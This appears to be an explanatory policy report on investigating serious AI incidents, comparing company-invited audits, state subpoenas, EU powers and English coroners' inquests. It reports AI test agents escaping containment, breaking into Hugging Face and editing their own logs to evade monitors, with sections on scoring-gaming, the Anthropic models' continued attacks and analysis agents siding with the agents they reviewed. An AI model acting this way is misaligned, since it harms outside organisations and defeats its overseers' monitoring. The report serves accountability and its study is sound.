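# Who should investigate serious AI incidents, and with how much independence

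## What an investigation is for, and who looks into AI incidents now

A serious AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes, or nearly causes, death, major injury, large damage or a breach of other people's computer systems. Someone then has to establish what the system did, why nobody stopped it sooner, and what should change. In the United States, a standing federal board with its own investigators does this work after a train derailment or a chemical plant explosion. In December 2026, AI had no such board, and companies, prosecutors, regulators and legislators each did parts of the work.

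The gap became a practical problem in July 2026. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face could study the traces left on its own servers, but OpenAI held the agents' instructions, messages and written reasoning, along with the records of who had set up the test and who was responsible for monitoring it. This raised the question of who else had a right to see that material.

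### Finding causes and finding fault

People can investigate a serious AI incident for two different purposes. In a safety investigation, they look for causes and changes that would prevent a repeat, and leave aside who is legally at fault. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which covers rail, road, pipeline and other transport accidents, describes its job as determining probable causes and issuing "safety recommendations aimed at preventing future occurrences". These recommendations are published requests to named recipients, who can usually refuse them. In a liability investigation, police, a regulator or a court decide whether someone broke the law or owes damages, and a court's decision is binding.

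One body seldom does well at both finding the causes of an accident and assigning blame for it, mostly because of incentives. Engineers who expect their answers to be used as evidence at trial will give them through a lawyer, if at all. A prosecutor needs a defendant and a broken rule, but many causes of accidents break no rule, such as a test that rewards the wrong behaviour or an alarm that rings in an empty office. A regulator may itself have contributed to the accident through weak rules or late inspections. Lawsuits also tend to end in settlements, after which nobody has much reason to keep investigating.

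Separating the two inquiries, however, makes witnesses franker only to the extent that the law keeps what they tell the safety investigator out of court. A firm that talks to the investigator may be sued the following week, and its lawyers know it. Separation also means that the people who learn most about the causes cannot order anyone to fix them.

### What "independent" can mean

OpenAI, its outside evaluators and a US senator all used the word "independent" about the inquiries of 2026. In this report, it means freedom from the investigated firm in four respects: who appoints and pays the investigators, who sets the scope, who controls the evidence, and who controls the published text. An inquiry can be independent in one of these respects but not the others.

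The Hugging Face case has an example of each. OpenAI chose the outsiders for its inquiry. MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026) lists the security firm CrowdStrike as adviser, and METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, as third-party investigators. On scope, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026), in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, cited a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the audit and allowed data on only a single week. A company can keep control of the evidence even under a legal order. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI answered the department's subpoenas (orders to hand over information) with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. On the text, Pacifici's *Brief independent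 investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces a notice from METR's account saying that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions. The notice is reassuring about what OpenAI removed, but it also confirms that the company could redact the account.

### Who was looking in late 2026

At least seven kinds of investigator can take up an AI incident, and their powers differ a great deal.

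| Who | What they can compel | What they look for |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Its own staff and records | The technical fault and a fix |
| Evaluators whom the developer invites | Nothing | How the AI system behaved, and why |
| Police and prosecutors | Records, searches and testimony, under a warrant or subpoena | A crime by a person or firm |
| State attorneys general | Documents and answers by subpoena; changes and money through a court | A breach of state law |
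| The European Commission | Information from the developer; fines | A breach of the EU's AI Act |
| Congressional committees | Documents and testimony, but only by subpoena | Facts for oversight and new laws |
| Coroners (in England and Wales) | Witnesses and documents | Who died, and how, when and where |

The developer starts with the logs, the staff, and the means to run the system again. OpenAI published a 38-page technical report on 26 August 2026. AI executives had been demanding more detail since July (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). In September, Blumenthal was still asking what role OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had played in overseeing the investigation. METR and Redwood sent three people, who worked on OpenAI's premises over six days. This was an invited investigation, meaning one by outsiders whom the developer admits on terms it has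 agreed to.

Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement. Criminal law is hard to apply to such a case, because prosecutors usually have to show that a person intended to gain access, and here software broke in without anyone telling it to. Florida's criminal investigation concerns a more familiar kind of harm, a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, and is examining whether ChatGPT played a role in it (ConsumerAffairs, 2026).

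California pursued the break-in harder than any other state. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The headline of Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* implies that others had already subpoenaed the company. On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI under state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. He wants civil penalties, an injunction and an order to end the nuisance. He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices in question, Boone (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

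California's case depends on whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. The state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out one company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published. A judge can decide whether OpenAI broke the law without determining which change to the test environment would have helped most.

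The state's inquiry did bring out one fact useful for safety. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But the California Department of Justice says the company refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. A safety investigator would want the details of every incident, because a pattern across 80 failures is better evidence about causes than a single spectacular case. California then went to court. By that time, at least eight other states were suing OpenAI over different harms, including dangerous medical advice and chatbots that they say coached people to kill themselves or others.

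On paper, the European Commission has the strongest position of any public body in the table. Its AI Office has held enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The AI Act lets the Commission demand documents, evaluate a model directly, and fine a developer up to 3% of yearly sales. In October the Commission sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had disclosed that Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. A Commission spokesperson said in December that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*), although press accounts called the requests an investigation. Formal proceedings could open in December or January.

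Whether the Act covers these incidents is disputed, because it exempts research and both companies' agents escaped during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the escapes could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers had already contested the Act's reach in October. If the lawyers are right, the regulator with the best tools cannot use them on these incidents.

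Two US senators wrote to OpenAI in September. In a letter dated 9 September, Blumenthal asked seven questions and requested answers by the 24th. He asked for a list of every incident in which agents had escaped containment, and he asked whether METR and Redwood had received unrestricted logs for the whole operation. Senator Josh Hawley sent 16 questions, due on 1 October, and announced that a Senate subcommittee on disaster management would open an investigation (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). The questions are good and close to what a safety investigator would ask. But a letter doesn't compel an answer, so a company can choose how fully to respond unless a committee follows up with a subpoena.

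Coroners investigate deaths, so one could look into a death that followed conversations with a chatbot, but not the Hugging Face break-in. A coroner in England and Wales may not name anyone as criminally or civilly liable, so an inquest is closer to a safety investigation than anything the attorneys general do.

### Laws that require a report

Legislators have worked on a related problem, making sure that the government hears about incidents at all. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The report need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened,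 and whether it involved internal use of the model. The Office must review the reports, but the bill gives it no power to question staff, demand logs or enter premises. The reports are exempt from public-records requests. From January 2027 the Office will send the legislature and governor an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. A large developer that fails to report risks a penalty of up to $1 million.

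The definition is also narrower than the name suggests. Most of it requires death, bodily injury or harm on the scale of a catastrophe, which the bill defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. Nobody has reported such harm from the Hugging Face attack. The remaining clause covers models that deceive their own developer to get round its controls or monitoring, but only outside a test designed to elicit such deception, and only if the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents reportedly coordinated to avoid detection, so the clause may well cover them, but a company's lawyers could contest each part of it.

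New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses a very similar definition. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the reporting deadline as 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has happened or has enough facts to reasonably believe one has. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. That office can write rules requiring further reports, including "post-critical safety incident information", and this power is the closest either state's law comes to allowing a proper inquiry. But the developer would still supply the information, and the state attorney general would enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that.

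The EU goes further and requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to investigate. The European Commission's *Article 73*, the Act's rule for high-risk systems in the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, generally allows 15 days for a report, but only 10 after a death and two for a widespread infringement or the most serious disruptions. The provider must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must also cooperate with the authorities and tell them before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. SB 53 has no similar rule to protect evidence.

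General-purpose models, such as those OpenAI and Anthropic build, come under another part of the Act. The European Commission (2025) noted in draft guidance on Article 73 that their developers have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The voluntary code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, adds deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. As under Article 73, the developer works out what went wrong and writes the report.

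Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments across the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam for rules on stopping a dangerous system, and found that none fully specifies what must be preserved when someone stops one. California's newest statutes have the same gap. Senate Bill 813 provides for "independent verification organizations" to assess the risks of new models, but LaCasse's account of the law mentions no role for them after an accident.

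### The mandate and the expertise

In September 2026 Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, argued in *The Guardian* that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts of the incident and OpenAI's conduct. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes them at length. As far as they knew, "the only people to examine this incident did so at OpenAI's discretion". They want Congress to create a federal body modelled on the NTSB. It could compel documents and testimony, but would open an investigation only when clear triggers were met and would limit each investigation to the incident itself. It would also take priority over other agencies, to spare firms duplicate inquiries.

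Their claim about agencies mostly holds for the US bodies, but it is slightly too broad. The NTSB itself is one exception. It investigated the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving Uber test car struck in Arizona in 2018, because the accident happened on a road. Its experienced investigators may therefore look into a traffic death caused by an AI system, but not a break-in by one into a hospital's computers. The Federal Bureau of Investigation is harder to reconcile with Arnold and Llerena's claim, since it has both legal authority over computer break-ins and people who know how to trace them. But its agents build criminal cases, and they have no duty to publish causes or to say how a developer should run its tests.

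Elsewhere in US government, expertise and the power to compel evidence belong to different bodies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, has expertise and early access to new ones, but Perez notes that this access depends on voluntary agreements with developers. California can compel evidence, but says it could not get past redacted messages. That may reflect a lack of expertise, or a company withholding information because it expects the investigators to sue. The second explanation seems to me too simple a verdict on a dispute still before a court, but a new agency's designers would have to take it seriously, because technical staff alone would not solve that problem.

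The remark about OpenAI's discretion has held up less well, since states issued subpoenas within weeks. Even at the time, as Blumenthal's letter records, uninvited outside researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website. The agents that wrote them identified themselves as OpenAI's and had used the site to communicate for weeks. The posts covered a longer period than the one week of data that OpenAI reportedly allowed its invited auditors, but the researchers could read only what the agents had left in public.

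## An investigation by invitation: OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026

The outsiders OpenAI invited had much better material than the researchers who found the German website. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, which are records of an agent's actions, messages and written reasoning during a run. They also published the terms they worked under, so readers can follow what OpenAI decided at each stage and how that affected the findings.

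### The attack

In early July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The agents were not supposed to have contact with one another or the open internet. But according to METR and Redwood's report, about 1,200 of them found a place to leave each other messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there in five days. Many had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way. Between 11 and 13 July, some 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that they reached Hugging Face's production systems and copied four private code repositories. Agents also altered some of their own records. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. Hugging Face announced the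 break-in on 16 July. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to connect the break-in to its agents the next day, and the company disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

### Seven questions

OpenAI, METR and Redwood reached an agreement on 29 July, and the investigators started work on OpenAI's premises that evening. The three investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, on contract to METR. They were due to work for two days. METR took no fee, as is its policy, but it accepted free credits for running OpenAI's models, and the investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 worth. METR could hardly profit from these credits, since they were used to study OpenAI's own data. But the investigators needed them to get through the data, and OpenAI could have stopped supplying them.

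The agreement limited the inquiry to seven questions. In shortened form, METR and Redwood's report lists them as follows:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally or only test them?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take steps to hide what they were doing?
6. Did they work together, and how?
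7. Did the test itself contribute to the behaviour?

The first six questions resemble ones METR had already proposed for inquiries of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was worth asking even though a company might well like a question that points to a fault in someone else's test. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its targets are impossible to attack in the intended way, and the investigators concluded that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways round the rules. OpenAI reached much the same view from its own figures. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other came from that group.

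All seven questions are about the agents and their test. The agreement left out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, the extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for putting things right. It also left out three items on METR's earlier list: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. For a safety investigation, the omission of training is the most serious, because OpenAI's engineers cannot tell what to change in the next model from an account of what the agents did.

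The outsiders' review also left out the decisions made by staff. OpenAI reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, that its responders traced this to an ExploitGym run, and that on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken over an internal service. They shut it down, made some repairs and restarted the cyber tests on 7 July. Both decisions fell within the dates that the outsiders were allowed to examine but outside the seven questions, so the only account of why staff let the tests go on comes from their employer, OpenAI.

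### The dates, the staff and the missing model

OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. It told the investigators that a model first gained administrator rights over the internal service on 26 June, and that the last significant attack on Hugging Face came on 13 July. The investigators could confirm the end date from the transcripts and Hugging Face's own account, but checking the start date was outside their scope. Almost every transcript they saw dated from 7 July or later, which probably explains the press report that OpenAI had allowed access to only one week of data.

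Two episodes fell outside the period the investigation covered. Agents had been leaving each other messages during training since May, and on 19 July agents broke into OpenAI's own systems and gained administrator control of a computing cluster. OpenAI says the second episode played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, but excluding it weakened the inquiry even within its scope. OpenAI copied the agents' messages on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough control to edit or delete them. The investigators thought such changes unlikely but could not check, because they had no transcripts from 19 July.

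The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers who were working on the incident, and describe them as forthcoming. They discussed the agents' behaviour and how OpenAI had put the data together. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They had to ask for data, and OpenAI decided what to collect.

The investigators also could not run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not either, because it had deactivated and encrypted the model. That may have been a sensible precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, but it ruled out the most informative experiment, which is to put the same model back in the same situation, change one thing, and see whether it still attacks. The investigators could report from transcripts what the agents had written before they acted, but they had little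 means of testing whether it was the real reason for their actions.

### What two more visits changed

OpenAI first provided about 80 transcripts selected by its staff. When the investigators asked for a broader set, it added about 200 more during the first visit. Staff had found these transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen that way will overrepresent the intrusion and is poor evidence of what else the agents were doing or why. The complete file of messages arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions.

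On 3 August the investigators sent OpenAI a proposal for fuller data, but said they could continue without it if they were free to state the limitation clearly. OpenAI chose that option because collecting the data would have taken much longer. On their second visit, the investigators checked how much they were missing by taking 100 messages at random. They found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and could trace only three of those to an agent in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the investigators' transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then gathered about 1,200 transcripts through a simple search for agents that had used the message board, and invited the investigators back again. This counts in OpenAI's favour, because a company bent on hiding things would not have done it.

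| Visit | Transcripts to hand | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | Nothing with confidence |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | More about the agents' reasoning and messages; most of the relevant activity still missing |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A near-complete sequence of events, including the altered records |

With the larger set, the investigators could see which agents had written and read each message. They had been unsure how sophisticated the coordination was, but could now trace how a few agents had assigned work to many others. They also discovered that agents had succeeded in altering some records. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained such changes. The changes they found were all small trials and easy to spot, but they could not rule out subtler ones. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals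 a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes Greenblatt as writing that the team's understanding of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" during the last visit. If the inquiry had ended after two days as planned, the public would have had a much vaguer report, with no mention of the altered records.

With more data, the three investigators had over a thousand transcripts to read in six days, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). They could not read them all, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. Greenblatt called the result, half in jest, a "slop-vestigation". The investigators' report acknowledges that the analysis agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One summarised a malicious act against Hugging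 Face without making clear that it was malicious. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it answered that the first might have overstated the concern, since other agents had approved the act.

The investigators noticed no outright lies by the analysis agents, though they were not confident they would have detected any. They checked by hand where they could. The counts of messages and participants are probably sound, because simple searches and tracing exercises support them. The claims about motives and concealment deserve less trust, because they depend on how an AI model interpreted other agents' reasoning.

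### Who controlled the draft

OpenAI could redact anything in the report that was not already public, except a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and removed some context on how it had trained the main model. It cited intellectual property as the reason. In return, the investigators could publish the notice about redactions that appears at the top of their report.

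OpenAI also sent comments or redactions on successive drafts four times between 2 and 24 August. In response, the investigators made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They say they stand by their substantive claims, but emphasis and tone matter in a long technical report because most readers will form their view of it from the opening pages. The exchange was also one-sided, since OpenAI used the inquiry's findings in its own report, which the investigators did not see until it was published.

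In a footnote, the investigators write that they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this "impacted judgment calls we made" in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. The footnote gives no examples, so a reader cannot tell whether the investigators only softened their wording or also left material out. METR had made a similar admission in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, writing that its need for good relations with companies had influenced how it designed the exercise, which included a "silent exit option" for participants. Admitting the pressure is honest but does not remove it, because even scrupulous investigators have to think about future invitations if they depend on them.

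### OpenAI's own report

OpenAI published its technical report on the same day, 26 August. It covers much of what the outsiders could not examine, including the message boards in May, the early warnings and the break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI also reviewed the training runs behind the main model and found that cheating had increased as the runs went on, and that the training process had sometimes rewarded it. No outsider had a mandate to check this finding, which may be the most useful one about causes in either report, or OpenAI's claim that the safeguards in its public products can make a model more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test.

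CrowdStrike's role was different from METR's. OpenAI writes that it engaged CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate key findings and suggest improvements, and elsewhere lists the firm among experts "retained to assist counsel". American companies often hire investigators through their lawyers because courts may then let them withhold the work from people who sue them. OpenAI does not say whether that was its reason. It also does not indicate which findings in its account of the attack CrowdStrike tested, though the firm may have checked a great deal.

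The two reports differ on why the agents attacked. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their tasks. The investigators concluded that most were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. The difference matters for prevention, because hiding the solutions would do little to stop agents that are looking for weaknesses in the scoring. The investigators' evidence is not strong, however. An analysis agent sorted 100 agents by their main motive and put about 60% under scoring and 30% under solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators had no time to check its work closely, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

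The reports also seem to conflict on the altered records. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but the investigators found altered output in the transcripts OpenAI had given them. OpenAI may have meant other logs. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report, so nobody cleared this up before publication.

OpenAI alone decided what to do next. It published a plan to harden its research systems, monitor the agents' reasoning more closely, change how it trains models and centralize incident response. The outside inquiry made no recommendations on any of this because remedies were out of scope. OpenAI therefore had no outside proposals to accept or refuse, and nobody else has an agreed list to check its progress against.

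### Whether the invitation was worth accepting

Jackson and Ford, writing in the AI publication *Transformer*, credit OpenAI for bringing in outsiders and call the three investigators some of the most respected people in their field. They also accept that there could be legitimate reasons for limiting the investigation's scope. But they object that a firm with personal, institutional and financial interests in the outcome "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". They expect the same to happen after the next incident.

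The investigators nonetheless call the exercise an "excellent precedent". They argue that bringing in independent researchers early, while the company is still working out what happened, is very valuable. They have a fair case. OpenAI handed over more than a thousand unredacted transcripts within three weeks, and the public had a detailed account five weeks after the company disclosed the incident. California, which had the power to compel evidence, says it received redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The comparison makes the invitation look somewhat better than it was, because METR could not sue OpenAI and had agreed to let it redact the report. But it suggests that a company will show more to investigators who cannot punish it.

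The inquiry is weaker as a precedent because it binds nobody. The next developer could offer two days and no return visit, or invite no one. Not all the investigators seem content with that. Jackson and Ford report Cotra's view that the public should not have to rely on companies to bring in investigators or share data voluntarily. The underlying disagreement may be about what a limited inquiry leads to. It could show companies that they can trust outsiders with secrets, and so lead to better access. It could also let a company tell legislators that independent experts have already looked into the matter. Anthropic later promised METR wider access, which is some evidence for the first outcome, although the two were already discussing an inquiry before the OpenAI report came out.

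### Anthropic's incidents and a longer inquiry

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to start reviewing its own tests on 23 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes how the company found the three attacks on outside organisations among 141,006 test runs. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 released malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. The prompts had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests, had left the connection open. The two victims Anthropic had reached by the time it published had noticed nothing.

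Anthropic first judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the fault lay more in the test set-up than in the models. Its main evidence was that Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic still blamed its operational security, but also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions.

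For a fuller assessment in September, Anthropic re-ran the models from chosen points in the transcripts, editing the evidence in front of them to see whether their behaviour changed. Mythos 5 carried on with its attack even when the edits made it clearer that the targets were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards treating the internet as a simulation. It also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Had Anthropic only read the transcripts, it might not have revised its first diagnosis. METR and Redwood could not run this kind of experiment on OpenAI's main model.

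Anthropic found a fourth incident because it was preparing to show its records to METR. In August, while assembling the transcripts, staff came across a set that the company's internal search in July had missed. It included an actual attack on outside systems from January 2026. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic announced in the same assessment that it had signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. The investigation would run for eight weeks at first, and the two could agree to extend it. METR would have wide access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees could share confidential information with it. In July Anthropic had also spoken of letting METR run the models involved. These terms clearly improve on six days and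 a fixed window, but they still depend on Anthropic, which says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary but must consent to any extension.

No findings from that inquiry seem to have been public by early December 2026. Two other pieces of METR's work at Anthropic that autumn suggest who might control the text of any findings. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that Anthropic could redact their review or veto its publication. Anthropic did neither, and they expected different terms in future.

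The other is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assesses how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say whether they depended on anything Anthropic had removed. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Because readers couldn't see that evidence, they had to take the conclusions largely on trust.

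## Coroners: a public inquiry into every death of a certain kind

OpenAI and Anthropic chose the outsiders who examined their incidents and agreed the terms with them. Coroners in England and Wales are independent judicial officers, usually lawyers, whom local councils appoint and pay to investigate violent, unnatural and unexplained deaths. A coroner doesn't need the agreement of the firm whose product is in question, and the firm cannot choose the coroner, set the scope or redact the findings. But the firm usually holds the evidence when the investigation begins, and in the best-known case involving technology companies, the coroner took years to get it.

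### From a death to a public hearing

Doctors and the police report deaths to the coroner. Regulations made in 2019 require doctors to do so if they suspect that a person died from violence, injury, self-harm, poisoning, neglect, medical treatment or work, or if the cause is unknown or the person died in custody. Under the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, the coroner must then investigate if there is reason to suspect a violent or unnatural death, an unknown cause, or a death in state detention. Suicide is an unnatural death, so a coroner must investigate one that followed conversations with a chatbot even if nobody yet suspects that the chatbot contributed.

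Such an investigation ends in an inquest, a hearing that is normally open to the public. The coroner has to establish who died, and when, where and how. Most disputes are about "how". In an ordinary case, "how" means little more than the means by which the person died. It also covers the surrounding circumstances if the state may have failed in its own duty to protect life, but a private AI developer's conduct would not normally raise that question. Coroners still have some freedom over how far back to look. Doughty Street Chambers' *Social media user data and inquest practice after Jools' Law* (2026) points to a 2023 Court of Appeal ruling on suicides. The ruling lets a coroner examine what made the person's mental health worse, and so read a chat history, before deciding whether those factors helped cause the death.

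The Act gives "interested persons" a right to take part. They include close relatives and anyone who may have caused or contributed to the death, or whose employee may have done so. A firm whose product is under suspicion can therefore qualify. All interested persons, including the family, can ask for the relevant documents the coroner holds, hire a lawyer and question witnesses. They can argue about the law but may not address the coroner on the facts, so a company's lawyers cannot sum up its case as they would at a trial. Hugging Face had no comparable right to question OpenAI's staff.

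Coroners are supposed to ask for evidence before they order it. If asking fails, Schedule 5 of the Act lets them require a person or organisation to attend or hand over documents. Albion Chambers' *Obtaining information regarding social media use in inquests concerning children* notes that they can also require a written statement. A coroner can fine someone who ignores the order without a reasonable excuse, but only up to £1,000. A large technology company would hardly notice that fine, but it might mind more if the coroner announced its refusal in open court, in front of reporters and a bereaved family.

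Most inquests have no jury. The coroner must call a jury of seven to eleven people after a violent, unnatural or unexplained death in state detention, or after a death caused by a police officer on duty or by the kind of accident that employers and others must report to the authorities. An inquest into the death of a warehouse worker crushed by a robot would probably have a jury. An inquest into a suicide at home usually would not, though the Act lets the coroner call a jury whenever there is sufficient reason.

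At the end of an inquest, the coroner or jury gives a conclusion, which may be a word such as "suicide" or a short narrative. The Act forbids wording that appears to decide civil liability, or the criminal liability of a named person. Nobody at an inquest faces a charge or a claim, and nobody may argue the facts, so a ruling on liability would be unfair to the firm. The coroner can still find that a product contributed to a death, and the family can take what it learned to a civil court. If prosecutors say they may charge someone with homicide, including corporate manslaughter, the coroner must suspend the investigation.

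### A report that states a concern and leaves the remedy open

The part of the process most like a safety investigation comes after the conclusion. If anything in the investigation raises a concern that other people will die, and the coroner thinks somebody should act, the coroner must report to whoever may have the power to do so. These reports were optional until Parliament made them a duty in the 2009 Act. *Chapter 16* of the coroners' bench book, the Chief Coroner's guidance on these reports, describes the threshold for a concern as relatively low. The danger need not have caused the death under investigation. But whether someone should act is a matter of opinion, and two coroners could reasonably disagree on the same facts.

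In a report to prevent future deaths (or prevention report), the coroner may say what is worrying and that something should change, but not what the change should be. For instance, a coroner can propose that a firm review its training or procedures, but not suggest what the review should conclude. The courts reason that the recipient knows its own organisation and should find the remedy. A prevention report therefore contains no recommendation in the sense used in this report, because it does not ask anyone to take a particular measure. This limit also makes it hard to check afterwards whether a firm has done what the coroner wanted.

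Recipients have 56 days to reply, unless the coroner grants an extension. They must describe what they have done or will do, with a timetable, or explain why they propose to do nothing. The Chief Coroner normally publishes the report and the reply. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *FAQs*, the names of those who fail to reply go on a public list twice a year. The judiciary's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths (PFD reports)* says a name comes off once the reply arrives.

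After that, the coroner has no power to chase a missing reply or ask for more detail about a vague one. The Chief Coroner allows the coroner to write to the family to say that the recipient has broken the law, but the letter should not "express irritation or frustration". The coroner can also forward a poor reply to another body that may find it useful, such as a regulator.

Prevention reports are a by-product of the inquest, so a coroner has no duty to gather evidence on wider dangers and should not lengthen the hearing to do so. A safety investigator would treat those dangers as the main subject. A coroner also has no ground for a report to a firm that has already dealt with the risk. This rule sensibly rewards early repairs, but a chatbot's developer may replace its model several times before an inquest opens, and the coroner would then have to judge whether the new model still poses the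 risk. If one firm's fix leaves a wider problem, the coroner can still write to a national body.

In the Australian state of Victoria, the Coroners Act 2008 lets coroners recommend measures to ministers, public authorities and other entities on matters connected with a death, including public safety. An authority or entity that receives a recommendation must say in writing within three months what, if anything, it will do, and the coroner publishes the response. New Zealand's coroners may also make recommendations. The Coroners Act 2006 requires them to link each one to factors that contributed to the death and to let the recipient comment on a draft, but it imposes no general duty to reply to the final recommendation.

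Victoria's version looks the most useful for deaths involving AI, because the public can compare a specific request with a specific answer. The English rule has one advantage, because a coroner with no engineers might well prescribe the wrong fix for a language model, and the developer could then carry it out and announce that it had complied.

### The Molly Russell inquest

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died by suicide in November 2017. Her family found that she had been looking at large amounts of material about depression, self-harm and suicide on Instagram, which Meta owns, and on Pinterest. The senior coroner for north London, Andrew Walker, opened an inquest that December and finished it on 30 September 2022. The inquest is the leading example of technology companies appearing before a coroner. It concerned recommendation algorithms rather than a chatbot, but the coroner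 faced the same difficulty of finding out what a company's system had shown one user.

At an early hearing, Walker said he would write to Instagram, WhatsApp and Snapchat to demand any data from Molly's accounts that could help explain her death. Adams reported in *Coroner Demands Social Media Firms Hand Over Molly Russell Data* that these were thought to be the first such orders in a British inquest. Companies had avoided disclosing data in some earlier cases, according to the campaign group Clean Up The Internet.

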